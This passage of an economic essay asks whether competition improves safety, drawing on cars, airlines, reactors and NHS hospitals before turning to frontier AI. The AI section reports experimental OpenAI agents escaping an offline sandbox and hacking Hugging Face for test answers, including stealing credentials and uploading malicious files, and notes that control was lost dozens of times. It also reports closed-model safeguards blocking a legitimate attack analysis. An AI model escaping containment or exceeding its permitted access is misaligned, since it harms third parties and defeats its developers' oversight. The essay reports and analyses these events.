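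The firm's share of the harm is therefore largest for accidents that stay inside the plant. Dubin and Rothwell note that Three Mile Island may have cost its owner more than it cost the public. The clean-up alone was expected to cost about $1 billion, and the undamaged reactor next door did not restart until October 1985. The 1986 Chernobyl accident, by contrast, did enormous damage outside the plant.

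Every owner contributes the same amount per reactor after someone else's accident, however safe its own reactors are. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how this affects how long owners wait to install a new safety system that cuts the chance of an accident by a tenth. With a contribution of $5 million per reactor, an average owner waits 3.81 years. Raising the contribution to $65 million shortens the wait to 3.58 years. Adding a 30 percent discount for owners that install the system shortens it to 1.65 years. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about costs and accident rates, but they suggest that linking a payment to each owner's own safety can matter more than making the payment larger.

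### Railways and British reactors

The NRC commissioned its 2001 review because most of the sales were new or still to come, and it wanted to learn from industries that had gone through similar changes. The review covers US airlines, US railways and British nuclear power. Bier, Joosten and colleagues also published a journal article on the comparison, *Deregulation and Nuclear Power Safety* (2001).

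Economic regulation had made the railways less safe. The government stopped railway companies from closing unprofitable lines, and by the 1960s many of the companies were short of money and putting off track repairs. Track-related accidents at the largest companies rose by about 80 percent between 1975 and 1978. Congress removed many of the controls on prices and routes in 1980. By 1985 the companies were investing about 4.5 times as much in track as in 1975, and by the mid-1990s collisions and derailments had fallen about 60 percent from their 1975 level.

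Deregulation doesn't fully explain this. The Federal Railroad Administration sharply increased track inspections from 1978, and track-related accidents began to fall at about that time, two years before the main deregulation law. The review concludes that the effects of better inspection and better finances are hard to separate. Finances did seem to affect safety most at struggling companies, as they had at airlines. A study of the 1960s found that railways with larger losses had more accidents, but that among profitable railways there was no clear link between profit and accidents.

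Railways could also police each other. They carry one another's wagons, and a company that finds an unsafe one can repair it and bill the owner. This may help explain why the many small railways that took over unwanted lines did not become a serious safety problem, despite having more derailments per mile than the large ones.

Mergers were more dangerous. After Union Pacific took over Southern Pacific in the 1990s, three accidents in seven months killed seven employees. Federal investigators blamed understaffing, fatigue, weak supervision and poor dispatching, and found no earlier signs of trouble at the company.

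Britain privatised its newer reactors in 1996 as British Energy, which then cut about a quarter of its staff over several years. Managers paid more attention to keeping equipment reliable and following the rules, because shutdowns had become expensive. But safety inspectors found that the company relied heavily on contractors and that some employees were working long overtime to keep up. From 1999 the regulator required nuclear companies to get approval before making major staff cuts.

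The British regulator had hired more staff before privatisation, while the NRC cut its staff from over 3,300 in 1993 to about 2,800 in 2000. The review warned that the Federal Aviation Administration had made cuts of a similar size around the time of airline deregulation and then struggled with the extra work.

British reactors had also received large subsidies in the first years after privatisation, which made it easier to pay for safety. In 2002, a year after the review, electricity prices fell so far that British Energy nearly went bankrupt, and the government rescued it with a £410 million loan.

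Low prices later hurt US reactors as well. According to Nuke Power Talk (2017), a nuclear policy blog, early concerns about deregulation were mainly about safety, but the premature closure of working plants turned out to be a major effect. Hausman warns that her findings may not apply to a plant that is about to close. Its owner has few years of revenue left to protect, so may decide that some repairs are no longer worth paying for.

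## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Economists usually name three things that make a profit-seeking firm careful: customers who avoid dangerous products, courts that make it pay for harm, and regulators that punish it for breaking rules. Competition works mainly through customers. It lets them switch to another firm, which makes firms safer if customers know and care about a danger. But it also gives every firm a reason to save money on whatever customers don't notice. The cases so far suggest five conditions under which competition is likely to make firms safer overall.

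### Five conditions

A firm can sell protection only to people who expect to need it, so competition helps most when buyers bear the harm. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives examples of harm to people who aren't customers, such as fishermen whose catch is ruined by an oil spill and families who live beside a chemical factory that explodes. They can't punish the firm by buying elsewhere. Carmakers sold side airbags to people who feared being hit by an SUV, but had little to gain from lowering the hood to protect pedestrians.

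Buyers must also be able to observe safety. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and prevents $100 of injuries will sell only if buyers know what it does. Some safety features are easy to see, such as the parachute Cirrus Design fitted to its small aircraft, which can lower the whole plane to the ground. Polinsky and Shavell credit the parachute for much of the company's rise to become the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes.

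The third condition is that failures happen often enough to learn from. Polinsky and Shavell expect the market to respond weakly when harm is infrequent, is hard to trace to a product, or appears years after the product was used. Engineers and regulators also learn less from such failures. In the extreme case of an existential catastrophe, humanity could not learn at all because it would never recover, as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

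A firm must also bear losses equal to much of the harm its failure does to others, and its managers must expect those losses when they make the decision. Volkswagen paid many times the estimated damage to Americans' health. Boeing's first $19 billion in losses was several times the value of the 346 lives lost, roughly $3.5 billion at $10 million each. The prospect of such losses prevented neither failure, because Volkswagen thought it would escape detection and Boeing's managers underestimated the danger.

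Finally, safety regulation has to stay in force. When every firm must take the same precaution, they all bear its cost, so a careful firm doesn't lose customers to a rival that skips it. As long as someone checks that firms comply, competition can reduce safety only to the legal minimum.

### The six cases compared

The entries below are rough judgements about each case as a whole.

| Case | Do buyers bear the harm? | Can they see how safe it is? | Are failures frequent? | Does the firm pay much of the cost? | Did safety rules hold? | Result |
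|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars before ratings | Mostly | Hardly | Yes | No | Few rules until 1968 | Few buyers chose belts |
| Cars with crash-test ratings | Mostly | Yes, for tested crashes | Yes | Partly, through lost sales | Yes | Carmakers strengthened their cars |
| People outside the car | No | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Weak or evaded | More US pedestrian deaths, hidden pollution |
| US airlines after 1978 | Yes | No | Small faults only | Partly | Yes, with gaps | Flying kept getting safer |
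| Boeing 737 MAX | Mainly their passengers do | No | No | Yes, but only afterwards | Partly | Two crashes |
| US reactors sold from 1999 | No | No, but inspectors can | Small faults only | For shutdowns, but not for the worst accidents | Yes | No clear rise in small faults, meltdown risk unknown |

Cars with crash-test ratings come closest to meeting all five conditions. They are also the best evidence that firms changed a product to win customers, since many carmakers strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. The five conditions gave the least protection to people outside the car, who fared worst.

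The cases in between show that one condition can partly make up for another. Somebody has to be able to see the danger and act on it, but it need not be the buyer. Electricity buyers know nothing about the reactor that supplies them, but government inspectors and rival operators can examine the plant. Airline passengers can't judge a maintenance programme, but the FAA can ground the airline.

A lack of failures to learn from is much harder to make up for than a lack of inspectors, because a regulator can hire more inspectors but can't gain experience of meltdowns unless they happen. Near misses help only if they have the same causes as disasters. Good scores can also miss serious problems, as they did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant while acid was eating through its reactor lid.

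Six cases, three of them about cars, are too few to show how much each condition matters. They also differ in many other ways, such as how quickly the technology was improving. And the table isn't a test of the conditions, because the conditions were derived from the same cases.

### English hospitals in the 1990s

English hospitals offer a separate test of whether observability matters. The National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients free of charge, has twice made its hospitals compete, each time under different rules.

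From 1991, local health authorities bought care from hospitals, which competed for their contracts on price as well as quality. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) reports that there was little information on the quality of care and no outside regulator to check it. Hospitals also couldn't keep any surplus, so they had little reason to attract more patients.

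Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, studied death rates after heart attacks. They measured competition in three ways, all based on the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Governments promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years, and then discouraged it. If competition affected death rates, the gap between hospitals with many rivals and those with few should have grown while governments promoted competition and shrunk after they stopped.

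Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates, and the gap was widest around 1995. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives that new technology saved. *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004), a simpler comparison of averages for 1995 to 1998, had found only slightly higher death rates where competition was stronger. The later result is more convincing because permanent differences between city and country hospitals can't easily explain a gap that changed with government policy.

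However, in *Competition and quality*, the journal version of the study, Propper, Burgess and Gossage found that competition shortened waiting times. Buyers could see how long patients waited, but figures for heart-attack deaths in these years weren't published until 1999. Hospitals seem to have improved what buyers could measure at the expense of what they couldn't, as the second condition predicts.

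The researchers caution that hospitals don't compete for heart-attack patients, because an ambulance usually takes these patients to the nearest suitable hospital. If hospitals moved money from emergency care to planned operations, where patients could go elsewhere, overall quality might even have risen.

### Fixed prices and patient choice

The second period of competition began in stages after 2002. The government set a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals could no longer undercut each other. From January 2006, patients who needed a planned operation could choose from at least four hospitals, and the hospital they chose received the payment. A website launched in 2007 published waiting times, infection rates and death rates. The best-run hospitals could also keep their surpluses.

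In theory, a fixed price makes hospitals compete on quality. If the price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient, each hospital gains by attracting patients from its rivals, and better care is one of the few ways to do so. Hospitals should keep improving care until the extra cost uses up the profit.

Two groups of economists tested this with differences-in-differences, the method Hausman used for reactors. The reform covered all of England, so they compared places where patients had several hospitals within reach with places where they had few. Both groups again counted heart-attack deaths. This avoids a bias that would affect planned operations, where a good hospital might attract sicker patients and so have more deaths. But it assumes that a hospital competing for hip operations will improve its emergency care too.

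*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found a change in the trend after mid-2006, when deaths within 30 days of a heart attack began to fall faster in areas with more hospital competition. An increase in competition of one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, was associated with an extra fall in the death rate of 0.31 percentage points a year. The average death rate was 13.82 percent, so this was about 2 percent of heart-attack deaths each year.

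Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared hospitals before and after the reform. They measured market concentration by adding up the squares of the hospitals' market shares, so a single hospital with the whole market scores 1 and four equal hospitals score 0.25. According to Gravelle and colleagues' summary, heart-attack death rates fell by 2.9 percent more between 2003 and 2007 where the index was 10 percent lower. Death rates from all causes also fell more in these places, but the difference was smaller. Bevan and Skellern report the researchers' estimate that the reform saved about 4,800 years of life annually. An earlier version of the study, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), found no increase in the cost of treatment.

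Together, the two periods seem to strongly support the second condition. Competition was associated with more deaths when buyers knew little about quality and could bargain over price, and with fewer when prices were fixed and more information was available. American research on fixed prices mostly agrees, although Cooper and colleagues mention one California study that found higher death rates in competitive areas. Its proposed explanation was that the government paid hospitals too little for heart-attack patients.

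### Objections to the hospital studies

Heart-attack deaths were falling in the 2000s for reasons other than competition. A national programme had improved care for heart disease, and it could have helped competitive areas more. Gaynor and colleagues checked this by leaving out heart-attack deaths, and found that deaths from all other causes had still fallen further where competition was stronger. When they also accounted for clot-dissolving drugs, the main cause of the improvement, the estimated benefit of competition grew, because use of the drugs had increased mostly in rural areas with few hospitals.

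Bevan and Skellern call both studies serious and rigorous, but they doubt that heart-attack deaths reveal much about planned operations. They found no significant relationship between a hospital's overall death rate and how much its patients said hip replacements or hernia repairs had helped them. They also note that nobody knows what managers did in response to competition. Competing for planned operations could just as plausibly have distracted managers from emergency care. On this view, the studies mainly show that patient choice did not harm the rest of the hospital.

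The most damaging objection is about timing. *Patient Choice and the Effects of Hospital Market Structure on Mortality* (Gravelle, Moscelli and colleagues, 2014) estimates the effect of competition on patients separately for each year from 2002 to 2010. At the start, hospitals with more rivals had higher death rates for heart attacks and hip fractures. This gap narrowed over the period, but it began narrowing before patients gained the right to choose in 2006, and there was no sudden change when they did. A study that compares only the averages before and after 2006 would wrongly credit the whole change to patient choice.

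Gravelle and colleagues suggest that several policies together explain the improvement, including the growing share of hospital income from fixed prices. If they are right, ending price competition may have mattered more than letting patients choose. That would still support part of the argument, because a hospital that can't win contracts with lower prices has less reason to cut quality that buyers can't see.

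Results also differ by condition. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) adjusted more carefully for the type of heart attack or stroke. They found that the choice reform reduced the death rate from hip fracture by 0.62 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 3.5 percent. The plausible range for the reduction was from almost zero to 1.22 points. The effects on deaths from heart attack and stroke were not statistically significant.

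Hospitals were actually competing to perform planned operations, but the results for some of these are worse. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that public hospitals with more rivals reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements after the reform and made patients wait longer. They think the likely reason is that the fixed prices led to larger losses on these operations. A hospital that loses money on each extra patient has no financial reason to attract more of them. But Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, found that the reform changed heart bypass patients' choices and saved lives.

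The evidence from the 1990s therefore supports the second condition better than the evidence from after 2006 does. The later reform changed prices, choice and published information within a few years, while NHS spending was growing by about 5 percent a year. Patients also made little use of the new information. Bevan and Skellern cite research showing that patients relied on their own experience and their family doctors, who had no reliable figures on quality either. Publishing a score may achieve little unless someone who makes decisions understands and uses it.

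### How the firm's share of the harm affects its spending

The hospital studies say little about the fourth condition, but a worked example shows why it matters so much. Suppose a firm can spend money to make one serious failure less likely. If it spends *x* million dollars, the probability of the failure is

0.10 × *e*^(−*x*/10)

where *e* is about 2.718. The probability is 10 percent if the firm spends nothing, and every extra $10 million cuts it by about 63 percent. The failure would do $1,000 million of harm, of which the firm pays a share *s*. The figures are invented, but the shape of the curve is realistic in one respect, because the first precautions achieve much more than later ones.

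A firm that cares only about profit will choose *x* to minimise its spending plus its own expected loss:

*x* + *s* × 1,000 × 0.10 × *e*^(−*x*/10)

It keeps spending until another $1 million reduces its own expected loss by only $1 million. For any share above one tenth, this happens at *x* = 10 × ln(10*s*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of the harm the firm pays | Safety spending ($ million) | Probability of failure | Expected harm to everyone ($ million) |
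|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 23.0 | 1 percent | 10 |
| 20 percent | 6.9 | 5 percent | 50 |
| 10 percent | 0 | 10 percent | 100 |

The firm that pays for all the harm spends the amount on safety that is best for society. A firm that pays for one fifth of the harm spends $16 million less on safety, which raises expected harm by $40 million. A firm that pays for one tenth spends nothing on safety. Its first $1 million of spending would reduce expected harm by almost $10 million, but the firm would save just under $1 million of that, so it would lose slightly.

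Now suppose the failure would do $100 billion of harm, but the firm is worth only $1 billion and can't lose more than that. It stands to lose the same amount as when it paid for all of a $1 billion failure, so it still spends $23.0 million and leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster. The best amount for society would be $69.1 million, which would reduce the chance to 0.01 percent. The extra $46 million would prevent $990 million of expected harm.

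Overconfidence has the same effect as bearing a small share of the harm. A firm that pays for all of a $1 billion failure, but believes the failure is ten times less likely than it is, also spends nothing to prevent it. Overconfidence may describe Boeing better than a small share of the harm does.

A legal minimum helps most when a firm's own incentive to spend on safety is weak. If a rule requires at least $15 million of safety spending, the firm that pays for one fifth of the harm has to more than double its safety budget, and its probability of failure falls from 5 percent to about 2.2 percent. The firm that pays for all of the harm already spends more than the minimum, so the rule doesn't affect it. Regulators rarely know how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk, so they may set the minimum too high or too low.

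The example assumes that managers care only about profit. Askell and colleagues treat this as a kind of worst case, since managers and employees usually don't want to hurt people, and they warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make it true. The example also leaves out the cost of delay, which can be much larger than the cost of the tests when firms are racing to be first.

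### Customers, courts and regulators

Customers can quickly do a firm great financial harm. In 1982, seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. Polinsky and Shavell report that the brand's market share fell from 35 to 5 percent. The manufacturer introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away bottles, and by the end of the year the share had recovered to 24 percent. The deaths were few, but they were easy to trace to the product and received enormous publicity.

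Customers can also punish the wrong firm. Audi's US sales fell by 69 percent in three years after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, but a government study later attributed the acceleration to driver error. Buyers act on what they believe, so a firm can lose many sales over a frightening but harmless problem and few over a product that slowly makes people ill.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that lawsuits by customers add little where market pressure and regulation are already strong. They think this is true of many widely sold products, such as cars and medicines, because journalists and regulators watch them closely. Lawsuits are also expensive, because the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive.

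The evidence they cite mostly comes from the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, when product lawsuits became much more common. George Priest found no visible effect on accident rates. Spending on liability and legal defence by makers of small private aircraft grew about ninefold, but two studies found no drop in fatal accidents that could be linked to it. Priest's figures covered all kinds of accidents, many unrelated to faulty products, so a modest improvement could have been missed. And even if more lawsuits brought no measurable benefit, firms might have been less careful if there had been no lawsuits at all.

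Polinsky and Shavell limit their argument in ways that match the first two conditions. They see a stronger case for liability when a product sells in such small numbers that few people will notice its faults, and when the victims are strangers to the firm. Liability may also help when buyers and regulators overlook a danger. For example, buyers may not understand the value of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones, but a manufacturer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to fit one anyway. Liability may fail even here, because a court can overlook the shield for the same reasons buyers did.

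Liability is therefore most useful where customers have the least influence, provided the firm can pay for the harm it causes. If the harm would exceed what the firm can pay, only rules that apply before a failure can do much, unless managers are careful for reasons other than money.

### The comparison with drug development

The drug industry is evidence that a race to market doesn't have to ruin safety. Drug companies don't generally skip safety tests to save time, even though the first to launch a new kind of drug can earn a great deal before its rivals arrive, and patients can't judge a pill by looking at it. Askell and colleagues attribute this to a combination of regulation, liability and customers.

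The order of events probably matters most. US law requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, usually through several phases of clinical trials. The government centre that reviews drugs had about 3,000 staff and a yearly budget of around $760 million in 2010, according to Polinsky and Shavell. A company can't get ahead of its rivals by skipping a trial, because it then can't launch its drug. Companies can still compete to recruit patients faster or analyse results sooner.

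Drugs also do fairly well on the other conditions. The person who takes a medicine is usually the one it harms. Common side effects appear in trials, and thousands of people can take a drug before millions do. Rare side effects are harder to detect. If a drug kills 1 in every 10,000 people who take it, there is about a 74 percent chance that it will kill no one in a trial with 3,000 patients. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and lawsuits sometimes reveal harm that had gone unnoticed.

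Askell and colleagues expected all three sources of safety to be weaker for AI. In 2019 they found few rules aimed at AI and little agreement on how to measure the danger of a particular system. Without an agreed measure, a regulator can't easily require the equivalent of a clinical trial. Companies might also move to a country with looser rules. And if one developer's system suddenly leapt far ahead, the gain could be so large that the prospect of losing customers or being sued later would hardly affect the developer's decisions. They admit such a leap is speculative, but add that very fast, steady progress could also leave courts and regulators too far behind.

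## What buyers of frontier AI want, and who else is harmed

Businesses that buy frontier AI care about some of its dangers, such as wrong answers and leaked company secrets. They have much less reason to pay to protect strangers, who would suffer many of the worst harms people fear from frontier AI.

### What business customers pay for

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argues that the market rewards safety. At a WIRED event in December 2025, she compared the company's reports on its models' failures to a carmaker's crash-test studies. On a Stanford podcast (transcript in McDowell, 2026), she said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which dislike risk and don't want a model that makes things up or gives harmful answers. She also said that until recently, safety and sales were entirely aligned.

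The comparison with cars only partly fits. A crash test measures danger to the buyer, while a report that users can trick a model into helping with a weapon mostly concerns danger to other people, so AI buyers have less reason to act on it.

Anthropic has kept growing while constantly talking about danger, whereas airlines decided long ago that talk of safety frightened passengers. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would end 2025 with sales running at close to $10 billion a year, over ten times its 2024 revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026).

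Some of Anthropic's customers asked for safety. A manager at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that clients in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt its Claude models were more secure. But Kahn concludes that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, especially writing code. Microsoft, which had used only OpenAI's models in its office software, added Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Kahn adds that most businesses would pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy, though this could change as the models become more alike.

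A reliable model does what the customer asks, but protecting other people sometimes requires refusing, so cases where the two conflict are the best test of whether buyers will pay for safety itself. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, faced such a case after OpenAI's AI agents attacked it in July 2026. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports co-founder Thomas Wolf's account. The company tried to analyse the attack with several closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. This is one anecdote from a company that promotes open models, but it shows how a safeguard against hackers can give an honest customer a reason to choose a model with fewer safeguards.

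Daniela Amodei described a similar conflict over Mythos. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners, to let them fix weaknesses in their software. Other customers wanted it too, and she called it "uncomfortable" to make them wait. In this case, customer demand pushed towards an earlier release.

No public figures show how much more buyers would pay for a safer model that was otherwise equally good. There isn't even an AI equivalent of the small surveys of Volvo and Subaru dealers conducted after crash-test results.

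Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, makes a different case for competition, arguing that developers under pressure to release new models also have a strong incentive to build better tools for finding bad behaviour. One such tool, Petri, tests a model in long, realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery, and a second model scores the results. Misaligned behaviour fell over 2025, with progress at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not, according to Rinehart, at xAI.

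This supports the weakest of the three claims about competition, that safety improved while firms competed. There is no group of developers protected from competition to compare against, and many researchers work on alignment because they are worried about AI, whatever their rivals do. Deception and flattery also annoy customers, so the improvement is weak evidence that developers will work as hard on dangers customers never see. Rinehart himself cautions that the trend may not hold as models become far more capable.

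### Tsoy's model of safety spending

Tsoy's model explains why competing firms might spend heavily on reliability. Suppose several travel agencies run chatbots on the same language model. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money through a fine or a damaged reputation. Each agency can make such accidents rarer by training its chatbot on more safety data, and the language model's provider can do the same for all of them.

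In Tsoy's model, an agency's cost of serving a customer is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *k* is the amount of safety data the agency collects and *n* is the amount the provider collects. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1, because the provider's data suit the agency's work less well than its own. The number *b* reflects how costly accidents are, *β* reflects how quickly extra data reduce them, and *a* covers all other costs.

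An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, and it can also take customers from its rivals. The second gain is worth nothing to the industry as a whole, because the rivals lose those customers. Each agency therefore has a stronger incentive to reduce accidents than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The incentive is stronger by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five agencies and *γ* at one half, the factor is about 2.3. If *β* is 1, the amount of safety data behind each chatbot rises with the square root of this factor, so it is about 53 percent above the level that would be best for the industry's profit.

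More competitors can still make every chatbot less safe. With five agencies instead of two, each sells less and so gains less from reducing its costs. Under the same assumptions, each chatbot has about 17 percent less safety data.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because it bargains over its fee with each agency separately and keeps only part of the value it creates. If it charges a flat subscription, keeps half the gains, and *ρ* is one half, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies do their own safety training, they make up the difference, so the chatbots are no riskier but the industry pays more for the same safety. If the agencies rely entirely on the provider, its underspending can make the chatbots less safe.

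Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety would raise spending, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophic risks. Its main version has only one provider, so it can't show what happens when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete. It also leaves out harm to outsiders unless that harm also hurts the agencies.

### A race to the top has no floor

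Dario Amodei's "race to the top" depends on rivals copying good practices. The usual example is a safety framework, in which a developer describes how it will test models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have one. Competition only partly explains their spread, because METR had proposed the idea and governments persuaded many companies to promise such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

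Critics reply that pressure to be safer doesn't stop every firm from acting unsafely. Anthropic wrote the first framework, and Meta published its own 17 months later. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* objects that Meta defined its danger thresholds very narrowly. A model that helps with only one important step towards an attack, for example, might not cross them. The Center also notes that nothing in the United States required Meta to follow its framework.

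Later laws gave such frameworks some legal force but left companies to write and check them, according to The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group, which tracks broken promises by AI companies, quotes Steven Adler's objection that these companies shouldn't grade their own homework.

Seventeen months is quick compared with the well over a decade that US carmakers took to adopt Volvo's three-point belt. But a good seat belt protects the driver whatever other carmakers do. An attacker who wants help from AI can look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so the least careful developers matter most. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave three companies failing grades, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

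Open models, which anyone can download, make this problem worse. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a common view that open models are three to six months behind the best closed ones, and users can sometimes remove their safeguards. If that view is right, careful closed developers may delay attackers' access to a dangerous ability by only a few months.

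### Who bears the harm

The entries below are rough judgements about who suffers first from each kind of failure and whether a business customer has a reason to pay to prevent it.

| Harm | Who suffers first | The customer's reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | The customer and its clients | Strong |
| Leaked company data | The customer | Strong |
| Abusive or dangerous replies from a chatbot | The person using it | Fairly strong, because the business's reputation suffers |
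| Sexual images made without consent | The people shown | Weak |
| Cyberattacks with AI | The organisation attacked and its users | Weak, because attackers can use another model |
| Help with making biological weapons | The public | Weak |
| Loss of control, when an AI system acts outside its developer's control | Potentially anyone | Weak, and the model may not even be on sale yet |

Customers can also be victims of cyberattacks that use AI. But a bank that buys a model with strong safeguards is no safer from a thief who uses a different model, so it has no selfish reason to pay more for those safeguards. It has more reason to pay for AI that finds weaknesses in its own software, and developers compete to sell that.

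The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing them. The study concludes that incentives are misaligned because the groups most responsible are not the most exposed.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. Perrigo reports that the models broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be offline, reached the internet and used a previously unknown method to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff did not direct the models and for several days did not know what the models were doing.

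A later lawsuit alleges that about 700 agents took part, and that they stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and reached part of the systems that run Hugging Face's services (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. Hugging Face said that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had gained access to five customer datasets (SGGP, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*). Wolf said that the agents stole nothing critical.

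The direct damage therefore seems limited, but the case is an unusually clear example of harm to third parties. Hugging Face and its users had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI's customers also could not have prevented the breach by choosing a safer product, because the models were still experimental. A customer can test a released model for wrong answers but can't see how safely the developer is handling the next model.

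The attack was one of several failures. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the state's complaint. SGGP reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. Stanciuc lists earlier cases involving the software library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state also says that some agents reached other organisations' employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

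### What the breach cost OpenAI

Customers did not desert OpenAI after the breach became public early in the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS reports that its revenue rose by around 50 percent from the second quarter to the third, to $10 billion. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* cites data on about 120,000 companies that use tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic received three-quarters of their spending at the beginning of the year, but by September the two developers' shares were roughly equal.

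OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attributes the growth in sales to a new model and better coding tools. Sales might have grown even faster without the breach, and there is no similar company to compare OpenAI with. Still, the breach put customers off much less than the better product attracted them.

Investors were less enthusiastic. OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it first wanted, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion. Mint attributes this to general nervousness about AI, so the result is weak evidence that investors punished the company for the breach.

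Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue OpenAI (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). He asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power, which is about one day's revenue at OpenAI's third-quarter rate. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026).

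In September, the non-profit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a California court to stop the company from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group also accused OpenAI of making outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. OpenAI called the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

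California itself sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, give up any unlawful gains and pay $2,500 for each violation. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab had found. Bonta's claim is close to the argument that competition erodes safety, but no court has tested it yet.

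The size of any fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts 80 incidents as one violation each, the total is $200,000, which OpenAI earned in under three minutes in the third quarter. If it decides that the company misled 100,000 Californians and counts one violation per person, the total is $250 million. Only the larger fine would give a company of this size much financial reason to change.

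Government investigations added to the legal trouble. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena in August. In September, Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

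OpenAI's largest loss so far may be time. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). For a company in a race, such a delay could cost far more than the fines, though outsiders can't easily estimate how much.

Other developers also faced some of the backlash. A few days before California sued OpenAI, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX together. The non-profits asked for a halt to further AI development, arguing that the companies can't adequately control their systems (Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*).

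### Liability at the end of 2026

The United States has no general federal law on who pays when an AI system causes harm, so victims rely on older rules about negligence, defective products and nuisance. A California law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz explains, but victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

That can be hard when a person also played a part in the harm. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The province will have to persuade a court that a report would probably have made a difference.

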